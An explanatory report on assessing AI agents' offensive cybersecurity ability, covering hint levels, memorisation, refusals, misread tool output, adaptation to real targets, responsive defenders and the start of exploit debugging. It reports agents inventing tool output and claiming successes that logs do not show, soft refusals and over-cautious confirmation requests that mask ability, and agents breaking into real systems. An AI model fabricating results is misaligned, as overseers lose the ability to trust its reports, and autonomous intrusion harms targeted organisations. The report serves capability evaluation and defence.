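It isn't clear why Fang and colleagues' result differs so much from the others. They used the smallest set of flaws and judged each success by hand, whereas CVE-Bench required one of eight specific kinds of damage, such as logging in as the administrator. The share of failures that a description of the flaw prevents seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the scoring, so a figure from one benchmark can't be applied to another.

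Chance also strongly affects the results. Liu and colleagues' percentages are averages over three attempts. If a flaw counts as solved when any attempt found it, GPT-5.5 solved 28.2% of the web tasks without hints, not far below its 33.0% average with hints.

### The same descriptions with stronger agents

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports the most recent CyberGym results. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, passed 85.3% of all 1,507 tasks at Level 1 with web search switched off, whereas GPT-4.1 had failed nine times in ten with the same kind of description. For most of the tasks, then, the description and source code gave a capable agent enough information to succeed, and GPT-4.1 had lacked something other than that information.

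The two runs differ in more than the model. GLM-5.3 used a different scaffold and had up to four hours per task, while GPT-4.1 had 100 steps. Ding and Wu ran only Level 1, so their result doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 needed the descriptions. It might have found many of the flaws from the source code alone.

*Feyospace-v1* (2026) provides a closer comparison because it reports results for the same models before and after further training on examples. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 9.75% to 51.29% on CyberGym. Before the training, it kept resubmitting candidate inputs and used the responses to guide its search. Afterwards, it needed fewer submissions to reach a solution. This looks like a gain in skill, although training on examples can also teach facts. Qwen3.8-27B improved much less, from 54.51% to 63.24%.

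### What else a description gives away

A description that names a faulty function also reveals where to look, which might help an agent even if it understands the flaw no better. Liu and colleagues' middle level separates the two by giving the agent the vulnerable pages but not the type of flaw. The pages alone raised success by as much as 21.81 percentage points. Searching was clearly hard for these agents. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page and 11% of those six away.

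A location should count as missing knowledge when the assessor wants to find out how much danger publication adds, because someone who reads a public advisory gets the location too. If the assessor is instead testing whether a model understands the attack, the location shouldn't count.

At CyberGym's Level 0, the agent also doesn't know which flaw it has to find. It may find a real flaw and get no credit because the repaired version of the program still contains it. Some of the gain at Level 1 could come from learning which flaw counts.

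Richer hints can include part of the finished work. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses only Level 1 of CyberGym, on the grounds that Levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair flaws, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of the flaws when it received an input that triggered the crash, along with the crash log. When it had to start from the beginning, it triggered a crash in only 24.9% of runs. Producing a working input is part of carrying out the attack, so an agent that receives one gets more than knowledge.

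The description may also be wrong. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of CyberGym's tasks (22.4%). In 110 of these, the description and the repair both pointed to a different flaw from the one that caused the reference crash. GLM-5.3 passed 63.6% of those 110 tasks, compared with 90.0% of the tasks in which Ding and Wu found no problem. If an agent fails after following a wrong description, the failure is very weak evidence about its ability to execute.

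Scoring errors both overstate and understate success. When Ding and Wu required evidence that the input triggered the intended flaw, GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. But 20 of its 221 failed attempts seemed to trigger the intended flaw and didn't count because the supposedly repaired program also crashed. A language model made many of these judgements, which Ding and Wu acknowledge still need independent checking.

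### Memorised solutions

If a model's training data described a flaw, the model may already have that knowledge in the run that is supposed to withhold it. Comparing runs with and without the knowledge then understates its importance. The opposite can happen if the training data included a working solution, because a short description of the flaw may be enough for the model to recall that solution and appear to have built it.

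Researchers usually check for memorisation by comparing a model's results on flaws published before and after its training data ends. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 flaws, 11 of which were too recent for it to have seen. It exploited nine of those 11 when given their descriptions, so memorisation can't explain most of its success.

Wang and colleagues made the same comparison for four models and found no statistically significant difference. However, GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, and with only 142 newer flaws, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. GPT-4.1 solved five of those 142 flaws without the description and eight with it, so the description removed only a few failures there too.

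This check gets harder with newer models. CyberGym's most recent flaws date from April 2025, so nearly all the flaws in the set were probably available to be included in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

### Refusals that look like inability

A model that declines to carry out an attack can look like one that lacks the ability. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes "soft refusals" by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the Cybench challenges. The model gave general guidance on how to solve a challenge but neither openly refused nor took the steps itself. Someone who saw only the answer and the score might conclude that it knew the attack but couldn't carry it out.

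Excessive caution has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that o4-mini often stopped early to ask the user for confirmation and solved under 3% of the CyberGym tasks. The wording of the prompt can also matter. Zhang and colleagues met refusals in their early trials, so they told the models that they were security experts assessing a system for vulnerabilities. After that, only two Claude models refused.

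Liu and colleagues excluded 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. This keeps refusals from counting as inability, but the success rate is then accurate only if the model would have done about as well on those attempts as on the rest. Refusals could also distort the comparison, because a detailed description might make a request look more dangerous and lead the model to refuse more often in the round where it had the knowledge.

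### The order of checks

Before attributing a failure to execution, an assessor should rule out the other explanations, starting with any that would invalidate the later checks.

1. Read the trace to see whether the agent really tried. Count refusals, requests for confirmation and broken servers separately.
2. Run a known solution against the target, and make sure that the description matches the flaw it triggers. Then look for failed attempts that did trigger the flaw and that the scoring missed.
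3. Give the agent suitable tools and enough time. In CVE-Bench, the weakest scaffold solved 2.5% of the tasks with the description, and a team of agents with an automatic testing tool solved 13% with the same model.
4. Repeat the attempt. In one of Liu and colleagues' networks, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a server with a ready-made tool, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and succeeded. An agent that sometimes succeeds with the same information has a problem of reliability.
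5. Supply the knowledge in stages, on flaws too recent for the model to have seen. Start with the location, add the type and cause of the flaw, and finish with any background that the description takes for granted.
6. Treat the failures that remain as failures of execution by that model, in that scaffold, at that date. The trace may then show which skill was missing.

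## Reading tool output

An agent can know about a flaw, run a suitable tool correctly, and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. The tester in the Tidemark example did this when she took the version number in the program's greeting as proof of a flaw. The greeting showed only which version number the program sends, and the supplier had already fixed the flaw.

### What reading involves

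The tester first has to find the output that matters. A scan of the company's network might return several hundred lines, of which perhaps one is relevant to the payroll file. The tester then has to judge how far to trust that line, which depends on how the tool produced it. A version number copied from a server's greeting is weaker evidence than a private document that opens.

She also has to notice what is missing. If vulnerable copies of Tidemark normally offer a preview feature and this one doesn't, the supplier has probably changed something, but she won't see a message about the missing feature. She then has to revise her understanding of the target, and may have to abandon an earlier conclusion.

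Picking out what matters in a tool's output can take knowledge. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called PentestGPT that extracted scrambled passwords from a practice machine and made 47 failed attempts to unscramble them. The format of one password pointed to a way around the login, which the agent never tried. A newer version of the agent looked the format up in its documentation and got in. Deng and colleagues partly attribute the older agent's failure to its long record of failed attempts, so it may have lost track of the format rather than failed to recognize what it meant.

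The newer agent also gives each finding a confidence score. An exploit or password that has worked gets 1.0, a confirmed vulnerability with an available exploit gets 0.8, a software version that matches a known vulnerability gets 0.5, and speculation gets 0.3. Tidemark's greeting would get 0.5. Low scores push the agent towards gathering more information before it attacks. The numbers are design choices, and nobody has shown that version matches are right half the time. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't tell a defender's convincing decoy from a service that really is vulnerable.

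### How much a warning is worth

The value of a warning depends on how common the flaw is, as well as on how good the tool is. As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose that 10% of systems are vulnerable and that a scanner flags 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are vulnerable and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 sound ones. The chance that a flagged system is vulnerable is therefore

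90 / (90 + 180) = 1/3.

The scanner catches nine in ten vulnerable systems, but two in three of its warnings are false because sound systems far outnumber vulnerable ones. The absence of a warning is more informative here, since only 10 of the 730 unflagged systems are vulnerable.

A second warning, from a test with the same error rates, would raise the chance from 33% to 69% if the two tests made mistakes independently, but they often don't. Two scanners that both take the version number from Tidemark's greeting will both be wrong about the repaired machine, so the second warning adds almost nothing. The tester would learn more from a different kind of check, such as trying to open a document that ordinary visitors should not see but that she is allowed to open as part of the test.

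Real error rates can be as bad as the made-up ones. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested whether leading general-purpose models could tell if a function in a program's source code was vulnerable. The task was reading code rather than tool output, but the same arithmetic applies. The models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the sound functions as vulnerable, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of all samples.

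The paper argues for specialised models, and the one it tested wrongly flagged only 9.7% of the samples that weren't vulnerable. About 90% of that model's warnings were right, but its published scores imply that roughly half the samples were vulnerable. If only one in ten had been, just under half of its warnings would have been right at the same error rates.

An agent can also investigate a warning before accepting it. In an example from *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a model without tools accepted a warning that a visitor could tamper with a database query. An agent worked through the code and found that the warning was false. A sum always came to 232, which was above a limit of 200, so the program never used the visitor's input in the query. The study also examined 103 failed attempts at this kind of checking. In many of them, the agent confirmed a different security problem from the one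 it was supposed to check.

### Failure patterns in penetration-testing agents

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested six systems on 14 practice machines. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were single models used as chat assistants. The other three, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, each divided the work among several components that ran on GPT-4. People intervened when a system needed help, so the results do not show what the systems could do alone.

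The failures included:

- **Invented or malformed commands.** Systems sometimes kept making the same mistakes even when the feedback could have corrected them.
- **Tool misuse.** One example was aiming a database attack at a service that had no database. Huang and colleagues call this "tool misinterpretation", but they mean using a tool wrongly rather than misreading its results.
- **Loops.** Systems repeated commands that they had already completed. The researchers attributed 68% of these cases to instructions with no stopping condition.
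- **Scattered state.** One component's findings failed to reach another, so a scan might not influence the choice of exploit.

The clearest misreading came from tasks that involved intercepting network traffic, which all six systems failed. In simulated cases, the captured traffic contained a username and password in plain text, but the models treated them as ordinary traffic. The models presumably knew what a login looks like, so they seem to have failed to pick out what mattered.

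Huang and colleagues describe one broad group of failures in which systems missed hints or could not complete harder tasks. They attribute half of these failures to information buried in long prompts, 30% to a tendency to always give an answer, 12% to the lack of any check on the real environment, and only 8% to gaps in knowledge. This supports the idea that the systems rarely lacked the necessary knowledge. But the researchers had access to the models only through the companies' public interfaces and could not see their inner workings, so they must have inferred many of these causes.

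They then added five functions to the three multi-component systems. The table gives the reported gains in percentage points of subtasks completed.

| Added function | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before any addition | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory of earlier results | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Structured messages between components | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
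| A check on whether a tool is needed before running it | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Planning that adapts to failures | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Monitoring of the network as it changes | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

These figures have a serious problem because the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100% in every column. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to do that three times, which suggests that the gains are shares of a total rather than independent effects. Taken at face value, the figures show that adaptive planning helped most in two systems and structured messages in the third.

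The starting rates in the table are also oddly low, since averaging the paper's success rates across its seven types of task gives 46%, 69% and 73% for the three systems. The same calculation does reproduce the paper's overall figures for the three single models. The list of failure patterns is therefore more useful than the estimates of how much each function helps.

### Acting before checking

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes in more detail how agents handle results, based on 900 traces read by hand. In tasks unrelated to security, three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1) created files, copied lines from long texts, and answered questions from data files and databases. An attacker needs to do similar things, but with no guarantee that the target contains the answer.

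The models often acted before checking. When Granite 4 Small had to answer a question from a database, it guessed the table and column names instead of looking them up, and succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts. When instructed to look at the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30. So the model could read the structure, and its main problem was that it didn't look it up before acting.

A wrong guess does not always cause an error message. In a harder database task, Granite sometimes guessed a region code, such as "SW", that no record used. The query returned zero, and Granite treated that as the answer. DeepSeek V3.1 checked zeros more often, but in some failed attempts it checked one and accepted another that had the same kind of cause. Zero was sometimes correct, so the only way to tell was to check which codes the database contained. The tester would face the same problem if she searched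 Tidemark for "payroll" and found nothing, because the company might file its payroll under "salaries".

Impossible results are easier to doubt. Llama 4 Maverick's code sometimes gave an average customer age of 0.0, usually because the model had guessed the wrong column name. It noticed that this age was impossible, looked at the real column names and corrected the code. It noticed and fixed an error this way in 21 of its 22 successes on that task.

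Irrelevant output caused mistakes even in DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three models. One task was to calculate revenue from a database with six tables, three of them irrelevant. One of these contained prices, and DeepSeek sometimes multiplied the order amounts by them, although the amounts were already revenue. This error accounted for all ten of its failures in 30 attempts.

Too much output can distract an agent, but showing it less does not necessarily help. In another task, DeepSeek had to answer six questions from four data files and again failed ten times out of 30. Each time it failed, it had read only the first few lines of the files and made assumptions about the rest that it could have checked.

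### Raw text and structured results

Most security tools print text for people to read. A scaffold can give this text to the model unchanged, or first sort it into fields such as machine, service, version and whether a login worked. A small change in format can make a large difference. One of Roig's tasks required copying seven numbered lines out of a long text. Maverick succeeded several times when it requested the text with line numbers, and failed when it requested the text without them and tried to count. This was not a controlled comparison, because the model chose the format itself, but line numbers would plausibly help by removing the need to count.

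Deng and colleagues ran a more direct test with GPT-5.2. In one version, the model typed commands and received the raw results. In the other, a layer of software checked each command before running it and returned the results in fixed fields. With the software layer, success on 104 web challenges rose from 54% to 68%, and the agent took over nine of 13 practice machines instead of eight. On a simulated company network with five machines, it took over two in both versions.

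The added layer also supplied documentation and ready-made action sequences, so structured output probably accounts for only part of the gain. The agent did not improve on the company network, which suggests that other problems limited it there. Deng and colleagues point to poor planning and to forgetting earlier findings.

Someone or something also has to sort the tool output. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) calls the component that does this a "perceptor". A language model can plan from raw text, but a classical planner, which uses fixed rules to search for a sequence of actions, needs definite statements about the target. A perceptor can produce these statements with hand-written rules or a language model.

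If a language model does the sorting, it may misread the output in the same way, but earlier and where the planner can't catch the mistake. For example, a perceptor could reduce Tidemark's greeting to "vulnerable: yes" and discard an odd reply that would have made the tester hesitate. A better record would be "greeting gives 4.2; flaw not tested", which keeps what the tool returned separate from what it might mean.

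### Telling a misreading from a bad decision

An assessor reading a trace should compare the agent's comments on a result with the tool's output before judging what the agent did next. Suppose an agent tries a password on the second machine in the Tidemark example, and the machine rejects the login.

| What the trace shows | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The agent writes that the login worked | Misreading |
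| The agent writes that the login failed, then tries the same password ten more times | Bad decision |
| The agent describes a successful login that the log does not contain | Invented result |
| The agent never tries the password and writes that it is valid because it looks like one | Trusting weak evidence |

The log has to come from the scaffold, because an agent's own account can be wrong. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives examples from security challenges. One agent described hidden text supposedly revealed by a tool that was not installed. Another reported a calculated value that differed from the real one. One submitted, with full confidence, a string that spelled out "fake flag decoded". Someone who read only the agents' comments might have mistaken the first two for sound work.

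Missed evidence is harder to find than false alarms, because a false alarm comes with a named suspect and an explanation, while a model that overlooks something often writes nothing about it. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), which tested how well models find signs of an attack in computer records, concentrated on false alarms partly for this reason. An assessor can catch missed evidence by listing the useful findings in advance, such as the password in the shared documents, and checking whether the agent mentions each one after it appears.

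When the trace is unclear, the assessor can restart the agent just after the doubtful result and add a plain statement of what the result means. If the agent then usually acts sensibly, misreading was probably the problem. The assessor can also show the model only that result. If the model interprets it correctly there but not in the middle of a long attempt, it can read the output, and something else in the trace is interfering.

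Misread tool output is hard to count partly because researchers categorize failures differently. Deng and colleagues sorted 200 failed traces from five agents, with two people coding them independently and then resolving disagreements. One category, with 16% of the traces, combines misread output with missing knowledge, so misreading alone should account for less. But another 16% went under committing too early to one line of attack, and an agent might do that because it misread output, for example by trusting a version number too much.

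Roig tried having several AI models read the traces, which would have saved a lot of time, but gave up. The models described plausible patterns and cited particular traces, but some of their claims did not hold up when checked.

### Do newer models still misread?

Newer models still misread results, at least when nothing checks their work. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on a practice network that imitates a company's Windows systems. Without additional checks, the models made between seven and nine false claims per run:

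- In 38% of these, the model had invented the tool's output.
- In 34%, it had taken an error message as a sign of success, for example by reading a failed connection as "access confirmed".
- In 28%, it had assumed that a username or password was valid because of its format, without testing it.

Only the mistakes about error messages are misreadings in the narrow sense, but the assumed passwords are also failures to judge evidence. The study then added a harness in which models voted on one another's findings and ordinary programs tested them. With the harness, 90.0% to 96.9% of reported findings were correct. The one false claim left in Opus 4.8's run came from misreading the scope of a permission.

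A tendency to misread tool output may not make a model much less dangerous once someone builds suitable checks around it. False claims of success may also waste little of an attacker's time, since trying a password takes seconds. Wrongly deciding that a machine is safe could hinder an attack more, because the agent may never return to it. Counts of false claims do not include those mistakes.

Voting works best when models make different mistakes. In the study of attack investigations, four or more of the five models shared only 19 false alarms when given the records in one format, and the paper suggests combining models for that reason. Voting would help less with Tidemark's greeting, because every model would correctly read the number as 4.2. One of them would have to test for the flaw to find out whether it is still there.

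## Adapting when the target differs from the description

Even if Tidemark, a fictional company, still has the flaw, the published method may not work on its unusual setup. To adapt the method, the tester has to know which steps are necessary for the attack and which only reflect the author's setup, and a list of steps rarely explains the difference.

### How real targets differ

A description of an attack rests on assumptions about the target, most of them unstated. A real system can break them in several ways.

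| What differs | Assumption it breaks | Example with Tidemark |
|---|---|---|
| Partial patch | A system is either vulnerable or repaired | The supplier blocks the published request, but a similar one still opens documents |
| Unusual configuration | Files and settings are where the description puts them | The documents are in a different place |
| Missing component | Everything that the method uses is present | The company has switched off the preview feature |
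| Several routes | The described flaw is the best way in | Any employee can open an old backup of the payroll file |
| No route | There is a way in | The supplier has fixed the flaw, and there are no others |
| Defenders who respond | The target stays the same during the attack | An administrator notices odd requests and changes the password |

If the target lacks a feature in the description, the tester can look for another way to use the same flaw. If there is no other way, she should stop, but it is hard to tell whether none exists or she just hasn't found it yet. Players in capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions don't face this decision because they know there is a solution. They can also treat an odd detail as a probable clue, whereas a real company's network is full of odd details that lead nowhere.

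### Changing a challenge but keeping its flaw

Researchers can test a limited form of adaptation by altering challenges that agents already solve. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capture the Flags* with Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a program without changing what it does. The flaw remains, and the tool runs a known solution to confirm that each version is still solvable. The researchers turned each of 16 challenges into a family of 24 versions. They tested nine models from 2025, some at two reasoning settings, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration tried every version five times.

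| Version of the challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All names in the code replaced | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with names replaced as well | 55.7% |
| Code obfuscated (names replaced, text encrypted, code compressed) | 28.4% |
| Redundant conditions added, then code obfuscated | 22.9% |

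Replacing the names hardly affected success, so the agents weren't relying on familiar names to recognise a challenge. Adding loops, conditions, functions and comments separately lowered success by 9.5, 2.9, 3.7 and 1.0 percentage points, a total of 17.1. Adding all four together lowered it by 34 points, even though the combined version had about as much extra code as each of the others.

The table understates the effect of obfuscation. Three of the 16 challenges only required running a program, which works however unreadable the code is, and the agents solved nearly every version of these. If they always solved those three, their success rate on the obfuscated versions of the other 13 was about 12%.

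It is less clear that the agents failed for lack of skill. In 97.9% of failed attempts, they used up their allowance of 200,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Only 1.1% of failures came from submitting three wrong answers. In one attempt, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the obfuscated code was compressed but made a syntax error in its unpacking script. After trying several things that didn't help, it wrote a working script, but it had too few tokens left to finish. Honarvar and colleagues did not test larger allowances, so some of the drop may reflect the limit they chose.

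These changes are also milder than the ones the tester faces. The code looks different, but nothing in it has moved, gone missing or changed behaviour. An agent that copes with cluttered code might still get stuck when the feature it needs is switched off.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals had up to ten hours each to find vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The Stanford-led team also built ARTEMIS, a scaffold in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and counted only what ARTEMIS found in its first ten hours. Each valid finding earned points for how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

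The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It combined several supervising models with Claude Sonnet 4, which did the hands-on work. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, while two professionals had 13 valid findings each, so its high rank depends partly on the scoring. The second version, built on GPT-5, beat five professionals, but only 55% of its findings were valid. GPT-5 beat just two professionals when it ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Much of the ability to cope with this network therefore came from the software around the model.

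Small departures from the usual setup sometimes helped the agent, ARTEMIS, and sometimes hurt it. Six of the professionals found a flaw in a server's remote management page. None of them found the same flaw on an older server, because its outdated encryption stopped their browsers from loading the page and they gave up. ARTEMIS worked from the command line, got around this problem and exploited the flaw. Eight professionals found a way into another system that required using a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, looked up the software's version online, reported some minor problems and moved on.

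Lin and colleagues then chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS five levels of hints, the lowest of which only named the machine. It found each flaw at least once, and the researchers concluded that its bottleneck was recognising what to look for rather than technical execution, which would make missing knowledge the main problem. But they made only one attempt at each level, and more detailed hints did not always help. ARTEMIS found the flaw behind the graphical interface when it had only the machine's name, but not when it had the fullest hints. A detailed hint may also reveal how a machine differs from the usual setup, which the agent would otherwise have to work out for itself.

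On a network of 8,000 machines, an agent can skip any machine that does not fit what it knows, so doing well takes less adaptation than getting into one particular machine.

### An attacker who moved on

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a criminal campaign in which the freedom to choose targets mattered a great deal. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to help break into over 600 FortiGate devices, which control traffic in and out of company networks. AWS thinks the attacker was one person or a very small group with low-to-medium technical skill. The attacker looked for devices with management pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second login check. AWS saw no use of flaws in the devices themselves. In several organisations, the attacker then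 took over the system that manages everyone's accounts.

AWS could examine the attacker's work because the attacker had left plans, notes and code on a publicly accessible server. The AI services had produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan. The attacker recorded repeated failures in the notes. Some victims had patched the software or closed the ports that the method needed, and others ran versions of an operating system that did not have the flaw. According to AWS, the attacker could not compile custom exploits, debug failed attempts or find creative ways around obstacles. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to a less protected one.

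This is good evidence from real crime that correct instructions can fail when the attacker doesn't adapt them to the target. But it concerns one attacker, and a person chose what to ask the AI services and what to do with their answers. It doesn't show how well an agent would have run the attack itself.

An attacker who can't adapt can still do a lot of damage by trying many targets. Suppose a fixed method has a 2% chance of working on any company, independently of the others (the figure is made up). The chance that it works at least once in *n* companies is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one company and 98% for 200. A single company with good security might reasonably be reassured by the attacker's lack of skill, but a government worried about all 200 could not be.

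### When nobody has promised a way in

Exercises may overstate what agents can do because they assure the agent that a route exists. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "presumption of guilt", since the agent can assume that its target is vulnerable. Some of its tasks mix vulnerable machines with fully patched ones that run ordinary software such as WordPress, and the agent does not know how many are vulnerable. The seven models tested did much worse on tasks with several machines than on single vulnerable ones. However, some of those tasks also required moving from one machine to another, so the patched machines may explain only part of the difference.

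Each of those tasks still has at least one vulnerable machine. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, does not guarantee one. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), the agent gets a goal and a starting point on a real product, such as a phone or a database, with its normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look.

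An agent can also earn credit for partial progress. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to see which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very probably got past the browser's restrictions.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges rated Easy and 30% of those rated Medium. The older GPT-5.6 Sol managed 14% and 15%. The ratings may be unreliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the Easy challenges than on the Medium ones, and Irregular has to estimate difficulty before any model has tried a challenge. Even so, GPT-6 Astra often succeeded against real products that nobody had made vulnerable for it.

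The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went further with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted attack route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be high.

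The models began without login details and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's account of how the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges. It resembles how the professional teams studied by Ceccato and colleagues worked, and it includes much of what AWS found the FortiGate attacker could not do.

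The test had several weaknesses. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the internet-facing machines, so the results do not show that the models could have got in from the internet. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment.

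Some of those differences might make a real network easier to attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies' networks. He also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

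There is also some evidence from real organisations. Over two weeks, AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. The search uncovered a previously unknown mistake in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's staff took part in the search, so the models were not solely responsible for the finding.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Nobody had prepared those systems as targets, so the incidents show that agents can succeed outside an exercise, but not how often they would fail.

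The guaranteed route therefore can't explain all of the newest agents' success, although it is still a fair objection to older benchmark results. Removing the guarantee also makes failures harder to interpret. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, it might have lacked skill, or there might have been no way in. The Astra models' success showed that there was a way in. If no model or person has solved a FrontierCyber challenge, nobody can be sure that it has a solution.

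### Defenders who respond

A defence can be a fixed obstacle or someone who reacts to the attack. *PACEbench* tested fixed obstacles, the simpler kind, with three tasks in which a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests, protected a vulnerable machine. None of the seven models got past a firewall in five attempts at each task. But the firewalls were up to date and had no publicly known weaknesses, so the models had to discover a new way around them. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

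In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks for an hour, with and without AI agents that defended them by reacting to the attack. They scored the attacker by the number of hidden strings, or flags, it captured.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
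| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The attacker adapted well when part of the network was open. In the smaller network, a defender secured the first web server within five minutes, so the attacker exploited the same flaw in the second. In the larger network, two known methods of gaining more control failed even without a defender, because the machines had the relevant patches. The attacker then found that a default password worked.

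The zeros are less impressive than they look because, in the larger network, the defenders blocked so many connections that no one could reach any server. A real company usually could not do this for long, because its staff and customers need the servers too.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used a more realistic pair of exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that employs three of the authors. The defending agent had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. In a military exercise, the number of machines the attacker took over fell from 16 to zero. In an exercise based on a company, the attacker took over 45% fewer machines and needed about three times as long.

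A smaller model defending the simulated company detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 had. The attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, because the smaller model did not replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. Evidently, a defender can also detect an attack but fail to respond properly.

No test on a live network has yet shown how agents fare against a security team that is trying to stop them. In the ARTEMIS trial, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. AISI acknowledged in April 2026 that its ranges at the time had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automatic protection on individual machines, but nobody was watching or responding. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre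 and colleagues, 2026), the think tank RAND also called for tests with active defenders, after agents solved all the challenges in its own retest.

Speed could matter a lot against such a team. The median run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. The defending agents in the simulated networks finished their first round of protection within 15 minutes. They had the advantage of already knowing their networks and not having to detect anything first, but a security team that noticed an attack early would still have had many hours to respond.

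## Debugging an exploit that fails

The tester adapted the published method to the company's setup, but Tidemark, the fictional document service, returned only a message that it could not complete the request. She understands the flaw but still has no working exploit, and she now has to find out why the attempt failed.

### Finding, triggering and exploiting

Finding a flaw means being able to point to the mistake in a program and explain it. Triggering it means having an input that makes the mistake happen on a running copy. Exploiting it means using the mistake to get something the attacker wants. With Tidemark, triggering the flaw is nearly the same as exploiting it, because a request that triggers it opens somebody's document. When a flaw involves a program's memory, exploiting it can require much more than triggering it.

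Many serious flaws let a program read or write memory that it should not touch. Often the first sign is a crash, which shows that the flaw is real but gives the attacker only a stopped program. To run their own code, the attacker then has to build and combine primitives, which are small, repeatable abilities such as reading a chosen piece of memory. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a "proof of concept" shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

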